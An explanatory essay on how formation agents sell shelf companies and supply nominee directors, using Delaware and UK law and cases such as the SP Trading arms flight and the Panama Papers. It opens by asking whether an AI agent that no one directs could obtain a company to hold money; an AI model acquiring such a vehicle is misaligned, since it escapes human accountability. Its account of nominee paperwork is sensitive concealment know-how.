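# Nominee directors, shelf companies and formation agents: how companies are supplied for hire, and whether an AI agent could use one

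## What makes a company a legal person, and which people must stand behind it?

Formation agents register companies for customers, and many also supply an address and handle the paperwork. Some sell shelf companies, which they register in advance and leave unused until someone buys them. Some provide nominee directors, who hold the title but act on another person's instructions. Their customers include ordinary founders, large corporate groups and people who want to hide money. A newer question is whether an AI agent that no human or organisation directs or answers for could obtain a company in the same way, and use it to hold money and make contracts. The answer depends first on what a company is in law and how many humans the law requires behind one.

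### Legal personality and limited liability

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, are one kind. Companies are another, and they get their powers from statute. Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the legal home of more than two million business entities and over 66% of the Fortune 500. The taxes and fees they pay make up about 37% of the state's revenue, according to Delaware House Democrats' *Harris Introduces Legislation to Modernize Delaware's Corporate Fee Structure* (2026).

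Under section 122 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation can buy, hold and sell property of any kind, anywhere. It can also borrow, lend, make contracts, appoint officers and agents, enter joint ventures and manage other companies. It has "perpetual succession", which means it continues when its owners die or sell their shares. Ordinary corporations may not take deposits or issue money. Under section 124, a contract does not fail merely because the corporation lacked the power to make it, so outsiders can mostly deal with a corporation without studying its constitution.

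A group with no legal form has to do all this through its members. If a reading club rents a room, one member signs the lease and becomes the tenant. An ordinary partnership falls between such a group and a company. Delaware treats a partnership as an entity, but under section 15-306 of the Delaware Code all the partners are jointly and severally liable for its obligations, so a creditor may collect an entire debt from any one of them.

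Software is even further from being a legal person. A program can draft a contract or send a payment order, but the money belongs to somebody else, and a claimant has to find a person or a company to sue. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add in *How to Count AIs* that it may be hard even to establish which AI agent did something, because agents have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. A company, by contrast, has an address for court papers and a name that no other company on the state's records may share.

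Limited liability is a further rule that determines who pays a company's debts. Suppose two potters, Ana and Ben, import and sell kilns through an invented company, Heron Kiln LLC. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a US form of company that "members" own and govern mainly by private contract. One of the kilns burns down a customer's workshop, and a court orders the company to pay the customer $400,000, but it has only $30,000. Under section 18-303 of the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the debt is the company's alone, and neither potter owes it "solely by reason of being a member", so the customer gets the $30,000. If Ana and Ben had traded as ordinary partners, the customer could have pursued either of them for the full sum.

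The word "solely" allows for exceptions. If Ben wired the kiln badly, he can still be liable for his own negligence, and a member who personally guarantees a loan owes whatever the guarantee covers. Limited liability protects a publicly named owner as fully as a hidden one. But secrecy strengthens that protection in practice, because a victim who cannot identify the owner cannot show that the owner's own conduct caused the harm.

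### Who does what, and who must be human

Ana and Ben own Heron Kiln, so they are its members. The owners of a corporation are called shareholders, or stockholders in American usage. Ben also runs the business as its manager. In a corporation, a board of directors has that job, and it usually leaves daily affairs to officers such as a president or treasurer. An authorised signatory is anyone whose signature binds the company, for instance on a lease or a bank form. Ben could give an employee that authority.

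The registered agent is the person or firm in Delaware that receives court and official papers for the company and forwards them. The agent need not own any part of the company or know anything about its business. People can easily mistake the agent for somebody in charge, because the agent's name appears on the public certificate and the members' names may not.

The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if other names appear on its papers. If Ana moved her half of Heron Kiln into a holding company, the holding company would become the member, but Ana would still be a beneficial owner. Beneficial owner is the only one of these roles that is human by definition. Whether the others must be filled by a human depends on the jurisdiction and the type of company.

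Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Directors do not have to own stock, and the section contains no residence requirement. The board can meet by telephone, or act without meeting if every director consents in writing or electronically. The section also allows the certificate of incorporation, the founding document, to transfer the board's powers to another "person or persons". Stockholders can be companies. Under section 101 of the same law, the incorporator, who signs the certificate, can be any person, partnership, association or corporation.

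A Delaware LLC does not need a human member or manager. Section 18-101 of the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines "person" to include trusts, corporations, governments, other LLCs and nominees, and any such person can be a member or manager, so one company can own and manage another. The LLC must have a "communications contact", a natural person whose name, business address and telephone number it gives to its registered agent. The contact can be a member, manager, employee or "designated agent", and so need not own or control the LLC. If there is no contact, the registered agent may resign, and the state cancels the LLC only if the LLC then fails to find a new agent within 30 days.

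The duties of an LLC's manager are negotiable too. Section 18-1101 of Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* lets the members' agreement restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties, the obligations of loyalty and care that people who manage others' property normally owe. Only the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing must remain. A corporation has less freedom because its certificate cannot release directors from liability for disloyalty.

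The United Kingdom takes a middle position. Section 155 of its Companies Act requires at least one director to be a natural person. The others can be "any legal person", including another company, according to the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*. Before that Act there was no restriction, according to a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2017). Parliament voted in 2015 to require every director to be human, but years passed without the government bringing that rule into force, and section 155 remains in the Act. In the British Virgin Islands, a Caribbean offshore centre, a company can have another company as its only director, though it must keep a locally licensed registered agent. Shareholders can be companies in both places.

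The Oxford post's author and the Chicago law professor Todd Henderson argue that the American rule requiring human directors prevents a useful experiment, in which a specialist service firm would sit on a board or, preferably, replace it. Their proposal concerns firms with staff and a reputation to lose. It is less persuasive when the director is itself a shell company, because a court can jail or disqualify a human director, but a claimant who pursues a corporate one may find only another company that exists on paper.

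### Registering a company

Ana and Ben first choose a name, which must contain "LLC" or an equivalent and differ from the other names on the state's records. They can reserve it for 120 days for $75. Next they need a registered agent with a Delaware office. The Delaware Division of Corporations, the state's registry, encourages people who use its forms to contact a registered agent that also provides incorporation services, so one firm may well be both their formation agent and their registered agent.

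The next step is the certificate of formation. Section 18-201 of the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* requires it to include the company's name, the address of its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent. Anything else is optional. The "authorized person" who signs it does not have to be Ana or Ben. Harvard Business Services, a formation agent, offers on its page *What is a Delaware LLC Certificate of Formation?* to list itself as that person and to appoint the first members and managers on the customer's behalf, without acquiring any ownership. The signer affirms, under penalty of perjury, that the stated facts are true to the best of their knowledge, but someone who signs as an agent does not have to show the state any evidence of authority.

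The Secretary of State must file the certificate if it conforms to law and the fee has been paid. Heron Kiln exists from filing, unless the founders chose a later date. The members also need an operating agreement, the private contract that sets out who runs the company and how. It can be written, oral or implied, and Wolters Kluwer's *Delaware LLC requirements* explains that it does not go to the state.

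Information about the company is now kept in three places. The certificate is in the public record, where anyone can obtain it. The registered agent holds the contact's details. The company keeps the list of members and managers, which a member can demand to see for a proper purpose but a stranger ordinarily cannot. The filing does not require Ana and Ben to tell the state who owns the company, who will manage it, what it will sell or where its money comes from.

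Corporations disclose somewhat more than LLCs, which file no annual report. A corporation's certificate names the incorporator and sets out the authorised shares, but it can describe the company's purpose with a general phrase about "any lawful act or activity". The corporation also files an annual report that names all its directors but not its shareholders, according to a notice from the Delaware Division of Corporations. The Division's *Annual Report and Tax Instructions* states that the report must now also give the nature of the business.

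Forming a company in Delaware costs little. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026) puts the state's charge at $110 for an LLC and from $109 for a corporation, depending on its stock. Service within 24 hours adds $50, same-day service adds $100, and one-hour service costs $1,000. Wolters Kluwer advertises a formation service from $99, including three months of registered-agent service. CT Corporation's *Delaware Entity Laws Compliance Checklist* (2026) reports that a 2026 law raised the LLC's annual tax, due each June, from $300 to $400 with effect from 1 January. If Ana and Ben forget to pay, they face a $200 penalty and monthly interest, and the company loses its good standing. It does not immediately cease to exist, so a neglected company can stay on the register after its founders have lost interest.

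### Shell companies and their lawful uses

A shell company has no staff or operations of its own. Heron Kiln is one just after registration, before it has rented a warehouse or bought a kiln. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Findley, Nielson and Sharman say in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that shells often serve legitimate purposes, and that a formation agent can set one up within days or even hours, often for less than a few thousand dollars.

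Many of those purposes follow from separate legal personality. Two energy firms that want to build a wind farm together can put it in a new company, agree on each firm's share, and keep their other businesses separate. A landlord may put each building in a separate company so that a lawsuit over one does not put the others at risk. Privacy can also be a legitimate motive. A developer buying adjoining plots does not want the last seller to know who the buyer is, and a person with a stalker has good reason to keep a home address out of the land records. But a money launderer can file the same certificate for an LLC as the developer does, with the same information left out.

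Buyers have traditionally chosen shelf companies for speed, since the company already exists and can sign a contract the same day. This is a real advantage where registration takes weeks, but it matters very little in Delaware, where the registry can process a new filing in an hour. A shelf company's main remaining advantage there is its age.

### Where the identity checks fall

Customer due diligence is the set of identity and risk checks that banks and some other firms must make on their customers and, when a customer is a company, on the people who own or control it. A registry that never receives the owners' names cannot make these checks, so they fall to two businesses that a company's founder can hardly avoid, the formation agent and the bank. Under standards from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering rules, formation agents should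 obtain certified proof of identity and be able to name a company's true owner promptly. Findley and colleagues report that, because of these rules, experts regard formation agents as a more realistic place to record the owner than governments or police forces, although the standards bind an agent only where national law has adopted them. Banks can also check owners, because a company without an account can own things on paper but will struggle to pay or get paid. Banks' "know your customer" rules, as Arbel and colleagues describe them, tie transactions to identifiable persons to detect money laundering and fraud. Delaware's LLC statute places a narrower duty on registered agents, who must follow state regulations on verifying the identity of a company's contacts and of the individuals on whom they keep records. For Heron Kiln, that means at least the communications contact, who might be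 Ana or an employee with no stake in the company.

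## How do shelf companies and nominee directors work?

A shelf company starts with the same kind of filing as Heron Kiln, but the formation agent files before there is a customer. Buyers who want to keep their own names off the register can also pay for nominees, and some agents supply both shelf companies and nominees.

### From registration to sale

The formation agent picks a neutral name, registers the company and appoints its own employees or affiliates to the required posts. The company does no business while it waits to be sold. The agent pays the annual fees and files any returns the registry requires, because a company that falls behind loses its good standing and is worth much less to a buyer.

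When a shelf company is sold, the agent transfers the shares to the buyer, or the membership interest if the company is an LLC. The original directors resign, the buyer appoints new ones, and the company notifies the registry where the law requires it. The buyer may also change the company's name. The registration number and date of incorporation stay the same because the company is still the same legal person.

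Ian Taylor, a New Zealand formation agent, was the only shareholder of S-Profit Ltd, a British company, on the day it was registered in July 2011. The next day the shares passed to Artem Zabora, a Ukrainian who was also the sole director. interest.co.nz's *Shell company incorporator Ian Taylor, who shot to prominence in 2009* draws on an Amnesty International report about the company. Amnesty saw documents that named S-Profit as the supplier in a 2014 deal for at least £34 million of arms for South Sudan, but it could not establish whether the arms arrived. Taylor told Amnesty that he had no knowledge of S-Profit, except that he had at some point been listed as a director.

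A buyer acquires the company's history along with its incorporation date. If a previous owner had the company guarantee a loan, the lender can still enforce the guarantee after the sale. Careful buyers therefore ask the seller to promise in writing that the company has never traded or borrowed. If the promise is false, the buyer has a claim against the seller, but the promise does not bind the lender.

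Agents also market a company's age as a feature. StAR, an anti-corruption programme of the World Bank and the United Nations, reproduces a typical advertisement for "Shelf Corporations and Aged Corporations". Age has some value because many young businesses fail, and lenders, landlords and customers sometimes treat the years since incorporation as a rough sign of stability.

That reasoning fails if the company did no business during those ten years. Its owner can truthfully give the date of incorporation, but claiming ten years of trading would be false, and using that claim to obtain a loan may be fraud. A clean record is also weak evidence, since a company that has never had a bill to pay will have no court judgments or missed payments either. Age mainly impresses people who check nothing else, because lenders who ask for past accounts, tax returns and bank statements will quickly see that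 the company hasn't traded.

### Disclosed and hidden nominees

In many countries, the public register names a company's directors and shareholders, so someone who buys a shelf company will still appear there unless nominees take those roles.

Many nominee directors are not used to hide anything. An investment fund that buys a quarter of a company often gets the right to appoint a director, and everyone on the board knows who appointed that person. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who ordinarily lives there, so foreign founders hire a local professional. Companies there must keep a register of their nominee directors and make it available to the Registrar and public agencies, according to *Guidance on Register of Nominee Directors for Companies* (2017) from ACRA, the country's company regulator. In *Faux corporate directors stand in for fraudsters, despots and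 spies*, an investigation by the journalists' consortium ICIJ, Jason Sharman, a scholar of offshore secrecy, says that most offshore companies and nominee directors do "pretty boring things", but that anyone doing something bad will certainly use a nominee.

Nominees need not be professionals. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a joint study by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, draws attention to informal nominees, such as spouses, children and business associates. A brother-in-law who agrees to be a director may have no written contract and no other directorships, which makes him harder to recognise as a nominee than a professional with hundreds of directorships.

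Using a nominee becomes deception when someone entitled to know who owns a company is given the nominee's name instead. In 2011 the head of the British Virgin Islands' Financial Investigation Agency asked Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers, about a company called Fincom Trade Ltd. An officer at the firm replied that the company's beneficial owner was Nesita Manceau of Port Vila, Vanuatu. Manceau was a nominee on the boards of scores of companies, and her passport listed her occupation as housewife, as the Miami Herald's *Did this Panama Papers housekeeper really direct a North Korean arms deal?* reports.

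### The nominee's documents

Suppose that Ana, the potter from Heron Kiln, wants to buy the plots around her workshop without alerting the neighbours, who might raise their prices. Her country's public register names directors and shareholders but not beneficial owners. She buys a shelf company called Larch Row Ltd, and the formation agent supplies Tom as nominee director and one of its affiliates as nominee shareholder. Ana's name does not appear on the register, but four private documents connect her to the company.

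In the service contract, Tom agrees to act only on Ana's instructions, and Ana agrees to pay a fee and cover any losses he suffers by serving. Ana and the agent each keep a copy, and nobody files one with the registry. An outsider will normally see it only if one of them shows it, or if a court, a liquidator or an investigator with legal powers demands it.

A power of attorney lets Ana run the company. Larch Row, acting through Tom, authorises her to sign contracts and operate accounts in its name. Ana holds the original and has to show it to anyone who would otherwise refuse her signature, such as a bank or a seller's lawyer. It shows that she has authority but doesn't prove that she owns the company, since an employee could hold the same document. The formation agent One IBC advertises a power of attorney that gives the buyer "full right" over the company, and describes its nominee as "just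 name only on paperwork".

Tom also signs an undated resignation letter on the day he is appointed, and Ana or the agent keeps it. If she wants to replace him, somebody fills in the date and notifies the registry, and the public sees an ordinary change of director. Mossack Fonseca routinely kept signed resignation letters on file, according to emails that the Miami Herald describes. An investigator who finds an undated letter has good evidence that the director never had independent control.

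The nominee shareholder signs a declaration of trust, which states that it holds the shares for Ana and must vote, sell and pass on dividends as she directs. Ana keeps the signed declaration, and the agent usually keeps a copy. Because the share register still names the nominee, the declaration is her best proof that she owns Larch Row. A bank that asks who the beneficial owner is may want to see it, so how well Ana stays hidden from the bank depends on how carefully it asks and whether she answers honestly. The formation agent is better placed than the bank or the registry to identify her, because it can hold copies of all four documents.

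### SP Trading and the flight to Bangkok

SP Trading Ltd, a New Zealand company, had this kind of structure. It had leased an Ilyushin-76 cargo plane that Thai authorities seized in Bangkok on 11 December 2009. The plane had flown from North Korea with 145 crates listed in its papers as mechanical parts. The crates held about 35 tons of arms worth over $16 million, including rockets and portable air-defence systems, which Security Council sanctions barred North Korea from exporting. The details of the seizure and cargo come from a UN panel of experts' report (United Nations, 2013).

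Woods (2010), a former detective, traced the names behind SP Trading through New Zealand's public company register in *The exposed nominee*. The company's only director was Lu Zhang, who directed 78 other New Zealand companies. Its 100 shares belonged to VicAm (Auckland) Ltd, which had the same address on Queen Street in Auckland. VicAm's director was Manceau, the nominee in the Fincom Trade case, who directed another 280 New Zealand companies. VicAm belonged to GT Group, the formation business of Geoffrey Taylor and his family, including his son Ian. Baldwin (2010) reported in *Company linked to illegal arms trade moves house* that VicAm was the registered owner of nearly 2,500 New Zealand companies.

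The register therefore did not name the true owner, but it strongly suggested that the people listed were nominees and pointed to the firm that had supplied them. The shared address also helped in other inquiries. *Kiss the Global Registry*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, found that Zhang, at the same Queen Street address, was the representative of a company involved in embezzling from a Romanian oil-services firm.

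Questioning the nominees would have added little. Zhang was a 28-year-old recent immigrant from China who cooked at a Burger King in Auckland. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reports that GT Group paid her $15 for each set of documents she signed, and that she had no idea of the arms deal until officials contacted her. Manceau's former husband told the Miami Herald that she had once been Geoffrey Taylor's housekeeper and had about six years of schooling.

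The formation agent, GT Group, knew more, but says it did not know what the company was doing. In a press release, *SP Trading Limited* (2009), it confirmed that it had supplied the nominee director and shareholder. It said that an unnamed "professional client" in the United Kingdom had ordered the company and had met the due diligence requirements on identifying the beneficial owner. Even if true, this could mean very little, because a Financial Action Task Force evaluation from October 2009, quoted by Woods, found that New Zealand did not legally require even its financial institutions to have measures for identifying beneficial owners.

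GT Group also passed on a statement from the British client. Its unnamed writers, speaking for SP Trading, said that a Hong Kong company had asked them to carry oilfield equipment and that they had relied on its packing list and air waybill, the document that records an air shipment. The United Nations panel found that the waybill SP Trading supplied had no number, date, signature or carrier's name. It listed the recipient as a firm at SP Trading's own address in Kyiv, but Ukrainian authorities could not find that firm in their registries. Other shipping papers on the plane listed a recipient in Iran. SP Trading's claim that it honestly relied on the paperwork is hard to believe, since any experienced carrier would have noticed the gaps in the waybill.

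The London agent had acted for two Ukrainians, Iurii Lunov and Igor Karev-Popov, who the panel determined were SP Trading's actual owners. Identifying them took more than three years and requests to over 12 governments, and the United Arab Emirates and China never replied. The panel could not confirm who in North Korea had sent the arms or who in Iran was to receive them.

Much of the evidence came from outside the company's records. The plane belonged to a firm in the United Arab Emirates headed by the wife of Aleksandr Zykov, a Kazakh air-cargo operator and long-time associate of the two Ukrainians. That firm leased it to Air West in Georgia, Air West leased it to SP Trading, and SP Trading chartered it to Union Top Management in Hong Kong. Air West denied any connection with Zykov's network, but it used the same fax number and email address as SP Trading's office in Kyiv.

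Union Top Management was about a month old when it signed the charter, and its papers listed a Spanish man as director. Spain had issued no passport or identity card to such a man, and the passport number in the papers belonged to a woman. The two companies hid their controllers in different ways. Zhang was a real person whom reporters and prosecutors could find, while the Hong Kong company's director apparently did not exist.

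Woods reports that contracts obtained by a Belgian research group showed SP Trading had an account at the Estonian branch of Sampo Bank, part of Danske Bank. The United Nations panel established that SP Trading had never used the account to pay Air West or the plane's owner, although a genuine lease would have required such payments. The panel also found dealings with a British Virgin Islands company that suggested money laundering.

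Reporters made faster progress by following the aircraft. An Associated Press investigation, published in the Otago Daily Times as *Shadowy arms deal, with NZ links, traced to Kazakhstan*, traced the aircraft to a small Kazakh freight company the month after the seizure. The panel named all three men in 2013 and recommended sanctions against them, but later accounts missed this. Findley and colleagues wrote that those behind the deal remained unknown, and the Miami Herald repeated in 2016 that nobody had publicly identified the mastermind. The panel's conclusions are investigators' findings and do not have the force of a criminal conviction.

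### What the nominee answers for

A person who becomes a director generally takes on the duties of one. Tom must act in Larch Row's interests, whatever his contract with Ana says. If she told him to empty the company's account while it owed money to a builder, he would have to refuse. Delaware LLCs are an important exception, because their members can waive most of these duties.

The High Court in England applied the general rule to Jonathan England, the only director of Grosvenor Property Developers, as Scottish Legal News reported in *English court finds two former directors of fraudulent property company in breach*. The company raised £7.6 million from investors to turn a derelict Bristol hotel into student flats, but never started the work. Jonathan England said that he had handled only the administration and followed the instructions of a man named Maneet Singh under a nominee agreement.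 The judge found that the authorisation letters were fabricated, and an earlier judge had been inclined to think that Singh did not exist. The judge held that even if Singh had given every order, that was "no excuse", because a director must act independently. Jonathan England owes £6,548,076, and the end of his bankruptcy will not cancel the debt.

Another man replaced England as director a few weeks before the company was wound up. He stopped answering the liquidators and never handed over jewellery that the company had paid for, and the court also held him liable, for the jewellery's stated value. Both cases show that a company's creditors can win against a nominee, but they may not be able to collect, since England was bankrupt and his replacement may have been in India or Nepal.

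Nominees can also be disqualified from acting as directors. The Singapore High Court (2021) heard an application from Thomas Haeusler, a consultant who had served on the boards of 35 companies he had set up for clients. He gave up his posts at his own firm when he learned in August 2018 that he was disqualified. He denied being a "mere nominee". By contrast, the Singapore High Court (2019) declared that Bijynath s/o Ram Nawal, a lawyer whose former firm provided nominee directors to foreign clients, was not disqualified.

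Zhang's punishment was very light. Baldwin (2010) reported in *Arms trading company director faces 76 charges* that she first faced 76 charges of giving false statements to the Companies Office. She pleaded guilty to 74 and asked the High Court to discharge her without a conviction. The court refused, according to interest.co.nz, and she was convicted but received no further penalty. The charges concerned what she had put on company forms and did not allege that she had smuggled arms. Manceau was never charged over VicAm.

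Robert Palmer of Global Witness, a group that monitors corruption, told the Miami Herald that such leniency is a mistake. Nominees often escape because they "cut such sad figures", he said, but prosecuting them would make the work less attractive. Woods would go further and ban nominee directors and shareholders. That seems too broad, because it would also ban the resident directors whom foreign founders openly hire in Singapore. Prosecution may well deter a lawyer who could lose a licence, but somebody who signs forms for $15 may not understand the risk, and an agent can easily find another signatory. Penalties for the agent who recruits and pays the nominees would probably be more effective.

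### The controller's dependence on the nominee

Using a nominee is a risk for the buyer because it gives somebody else legal power over the buyer's property. One IBC wrongly tells buyers on its sales page that there is no risk. The Singapore High Court noted that Haeusler's clients had to place a high degree of trust in him. He controlled the companies that owned their assets, about $1 billion in total, and could sign on the bank accounts.

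Tom could use the same position against Ana. He could sell one of Larch Row's plots and disappear with the money, or cancel her power of attorney and tell the bank to ignore her. The undated resignation letter would let her remove him, but it would not bring back the land. He might also resign, leaving the company with nobody who could lawfully act for it until Ana found a replacement.

Ana can enforce her contracts, but to sue Tom or the nominee shareholder she would probably have to show a court her declaration of trust, which would make her name public. She might accept that, since she was only hiding a property purchase. A controller who is hiding stolen money or breaking sanctions can hardly risk suing, so the nominee has more power over a criminal than over an honest client.

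Controllers can reduce the danger by using people they have known for years. Justice For Myanmar, a campaign group, alleges in *Sky Aviator network's Thai money laundering scheme revealed* (2026) that an arms broker transferred his shares in two Singapore companies, on paper, to his longtime nominee director in 2022. It says Thai subsidiaries of those companies are now buying into a listed Thai firm. But a long relationship also leaves evidence that investigators can find.

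The opposite approach is to choose a nominee who knows nothing. Jack Blum, a Washington lawyer who has investigated money laundering for decades, told the Miami Herald that most nominees could not name the real owner even under torture. An ignorant nominee cannot betray the controller, but someone, usually the formation agent, has to pass on the instructions and collect the fees. Woods predicted that prosecutors would offer nominee providers plea bargains in exchange for their clients' names. An agent with thousands of customers may keep all their names in one set of files, so a single leak can expose them all.

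## What did the Panama Papers show about the trade?

Somebody copied 11.5 million documents from the computers of Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm that gave investigators a nominee's name in the Fincom Trade case. On 3 April 2016, news organisations around the world began publishing stories based on them, under the name Panama Papers. The documents date from 1977 to the end of 2015 and concern 214,488 companies, trusts and other offshore entities. They include internal emails, which staff did not expect outsiders to read, about how this large formation agent dealt with customers, nominees and identity checks.

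### Who read the files, and how

The source, known only as John Doe, first contacted a German journalist by asking "Interested in data?", according to CBC's *Panama Papers leak has led to nearly $2B in recouped taxes* (2025). John Doe gave the files to Süddeutsche Zeitung, a Munich newspaper, which shared them with the journalists' consortium ICIJ. More than 370 journalists from 76 countries reviewed them, and ICIJ (2016) reports that none of the news organisations paid for them. German tax authorities had earlier bought a smaller set of the firm's documents from a whistleblower, which led to raids on Commerzbank in early 2015.

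The larger leak consisted of emails, spreadsheets, passport copies and company papers. Reporters checked names from it against company filings, property records, financial disclosures and court documents, because an email records only what its writer believed or wanted a colleague to believe. For example, one Mossack Fonseca official met Steven Goodwin, a customer caught up in a South African investment fraud, at a Manhattan hotel and afterwards told colleagues that Goodwin was just "a victim of the circumstances". Goodwin later pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering and got ten years in prison.

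### A wholesale business

Jürgen Mossack and Ramón Fonseca merged their law practices in 1986. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, ranked their firm as the fifth-largest provider of offshore services. Slightly more than half the companies in its files, 113,648, were in the British Virgin Islands, while 48,360 were in Panama and only 148 in the United Kingdom. The firm formed companies to order and also sold them off the shelf.

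Mossack Fonseca's direct customers were mostly other professionals. If Ana had bought Larch Row through a wealth adviser in Geneva, the adviser would have ordered the company from Mossack Fonseca and passed on her instructions, and the firm might never have corresponded with her. ICIJ counted more than 14,000 banks, law firms, company incorporators and other middlemen in the files. Over 500 were banks or their subsidiaries and branches. HSBC and its affiliates created more than 2,300 companies through the firm, and UBS more than 1,100. Banks set up nearly 15,600 companies altogether, about 7% of the entities in the files, so lawyers, accountants and other middlemen presumably ordered most of the rest.

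Mossack Fonseca said that these middlemen were its true clients and that they added further layers of oversight. Fonseca compared the firm to a car factory, which is not to blame if someone uses one of its cars in a robbery. The comparison leaves out the firm's work after it sold a company, which included supplying directors year after year, keeping the company's papers and sometimes altering them.

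In a 2007 email exchange, the firm's employees discussed charging $8.75 for each month by which they backdated a corporate document, so backdating one by ten years would have cost $1,050. The firm told reporters that backdating was "a well-founded and accepted practice" that did not aim to hide unlawful acts. People do sometimes write down an earlier agreement and state openly when it took effect, but a false date can make it appear that an owner gave up an asset before a creditor or tax inspector came looking for it.

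Some customers paid much more than the standard fees. Graham Maddock, whom a South African court later jailed over the same fraud as Goodwin, paid $59,000 in 2005 and 2006 for two sets of offshore companies, and the firm recorded that he had received "the VIP service".

### Leticia Montoya and the other employed nominees

The firm offered customers its own employees as nominee directors. The best-known example was Leticia Montoya, a clerk who lived in a working-class district outside Panama City. The Miami Herald reported that, by one tally of the leaked archive, she had been on the boards of 10,969 companies.

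Other outlets give the figure as 10,967. Panamá América's *Mossack Fonseca* attributes it to Panama's Public Registry, while Confidencial, a Nicaraguan news site, attributes it to the leaked documents. The Herald's figure of 10,969 is the better one to use because the newspaper's parent company was among ICIJ's partners and could search the archive. The difference of two companies hardly matters, but the tally covers several decades, so Montoya did not necessarily hold close to 10,969 posts at once.

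Two colleagues had comparable records. Francis Perez had been a director of 10,544 entities and Katia Solano of 5,296. Adding the three totals would overstate the number of companies, since the firm often put several nominees on one board.

The reported fee of $150 a year was what the firm charged a customer, per company, for supplying nominal directors, not what Montoya was paid. According to a document from the end of 2015, her salary was $900 a month, or $10,800 a year. If the $150 fee is right, the charges for 72 companies would have covered it. Italo Antinori, the lawyer whom Panamá América cites for the fee, estimated that Montoya's name brought in $1.5 million a year. That is probably too high, because it assumes that nearly all her companies were active and paying at once, and a single fee may have covered a whole board rather than Montoya alone.

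Someone who looked up the directors of a customer's company would find Montoya's name instead of one that might have attracted attention. She was an office worker in Panama, and she chaired the board of a Panamanian company called Nicstate Development. Confidencial links Nicstate to Arnoldo Alemán, a former president of Nicaragua whom the next government accused of corruption.

Some nominees knew more about their companies than the Burger King cook in the SP Trading case did. Jürgen Mossack was one of three nominee directors of Feberion Inc., a Panamanian company. His firm set it up 16 months after robbers stole nearly 7,000 gold bars from the Brink's-Mat warehouse at Heathrow Airport in 1983. In a 1986 memo that ICIJ found in the files, he wrote that Feberion was "apparently involved in the management of money from the famous theft". The man behind it was Gordon Parry, who laundered money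 for the robbers.

British police obtained the two share certificates that controlled Feberion. Mossack Fonseca then arranged for the company to issue 98 new shares, which reduced the police's holding to 2% and allowed whoever held the new shares to outvote them. The firm did not end its relationship with Feberion until 1995, three years after Parry went to prison. A spokesman said that allegations of shielding the proceeds were "entirely false" and that Mossack had never dealt with Parry. But Mossack's own memo makes it hard to argue that he knew nothing about where the money might have come from.

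A nominee's conviction could also embarrass Mossack Fonseca. Malchus Irvin Boncamper, an accountant on the Caribbean island of St Kitts, was nominee director of 30 companies the firm had created. In 2011 he pleaded guilty in a US court to helping fraudsters launder their profits. They had sold a fake insurance policy to a tour-boat company, whose customers discovered the fraud only after a boat sank and 20 elderly passengers drowned. Mossack Fonseca told its offices to replace Boncamper and backdate the paperwork, in some cases by a decade, so that he would seem to have left long before his conviction.

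### How little the firm knew about the owners

Mossack Fonseca, a formation agent, often had no record of who really owned the companies it set up. In 2015 its own auditors found that it knew the real owners of only 204 of the 14,086 companies it had incorporated in the Seychelles, or about 1.4%. Many of those companies were no longer active, but even if all 204 had been among the 5,379 still active in April 2016, the firm would have known the owners of fewer than 4% of the active companies.

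A second leak contains the firm's records from early 2016 to the end of 2017. Staff discovered the data breach on 9 March 2016 and started trying to find out who their customers were. ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm’s Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients* reports that two months later the firm still could not identify the owners of over 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands and 75% of its 10,500 in Panama, its two main centres. That is almost 28,000 companies with owners the firm could not name. These are the most useful numbers in either leak because they come from the firm's own records, and the firm had a strong interest in lower ones.

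The emails show that the gap was so hard to close because the firm had to ask the middlemen, and some of them no longer knew either. Nicole Didi, a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of its companies, replied that a client had disappeared and she could not find him. The firm suggested that a Uruguayan accountant write out and backdate a document about who owned a company controlled by the family of Argentina's president. He refused, reportedly because a handwriting expert would easily expose it.

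It was sometimes legal for a formation agent not to know an owner's name. EuroLatamLex's *Panama Papers* explains that the law of the British Virgin Islands at the time let agents rely on banks, lawyers and other intermediaries abroad to check owners' identities. The firm's lawyer, Guillermina McDonald, said that it "always" knew what it was required to know. Regulators in at least two places disagreed. The British Virgin Islands fined the firm $37,500 for incorporating a company for a son of Hosni Mubarak, the former Egyptian president, without noticing who he was. The Seychelles' financial crime agency found that the firm's office there had broken six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations.

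Relying on middlemen can work if each one does the check and can produce the result on request. With Mossack Fonseca, a bank or adviser could assume that the Panamanian lawyers were examining the company, while the lawyers assumed that the bank or adviser had examined the owner. An investigator who served the firm with a valid demand might therefore have got only the name of a middleman in another country. This protected a customer who wanted to stay hidden better than a promise of secrecy would have, because the firm's staff could not reveal the owner's name if they didn't have it.

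### Closure and the prosecutions

Mossack Fonseca lost customers quickly. Ignacio Frechou, a Uruguayan financial planner, wrote sympathetically that "the main purpose of this type of structures has been broken: confidentiality". The firm cut its fees, closed offices and offered to rename some customers' companies. It renamed its business in Samoa and passed clients in Panama to Orbis Legal Services, which hired some of Mossack Fonseca's employees. In March 2018, Mossack Fonseca announced that it would close. Global Witness warned that criminals would "simply need to find someone else" (*Statement on news that Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca is to close*, 2018).

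In February 2017 Panama's attorney general had Mossack and Fonseca arrested on money-laundering charges connected to Lava Jato, or "Car Wash", a bribery scandal centred on Brazil's state oil company. They spent several months in jail before making bail. In June 2022 a Panamanian court acquitted them and 37 other people in a separate money-laundering case, as ABC News' *Judge acquits 28 people accused in Panama Papers case* reports.

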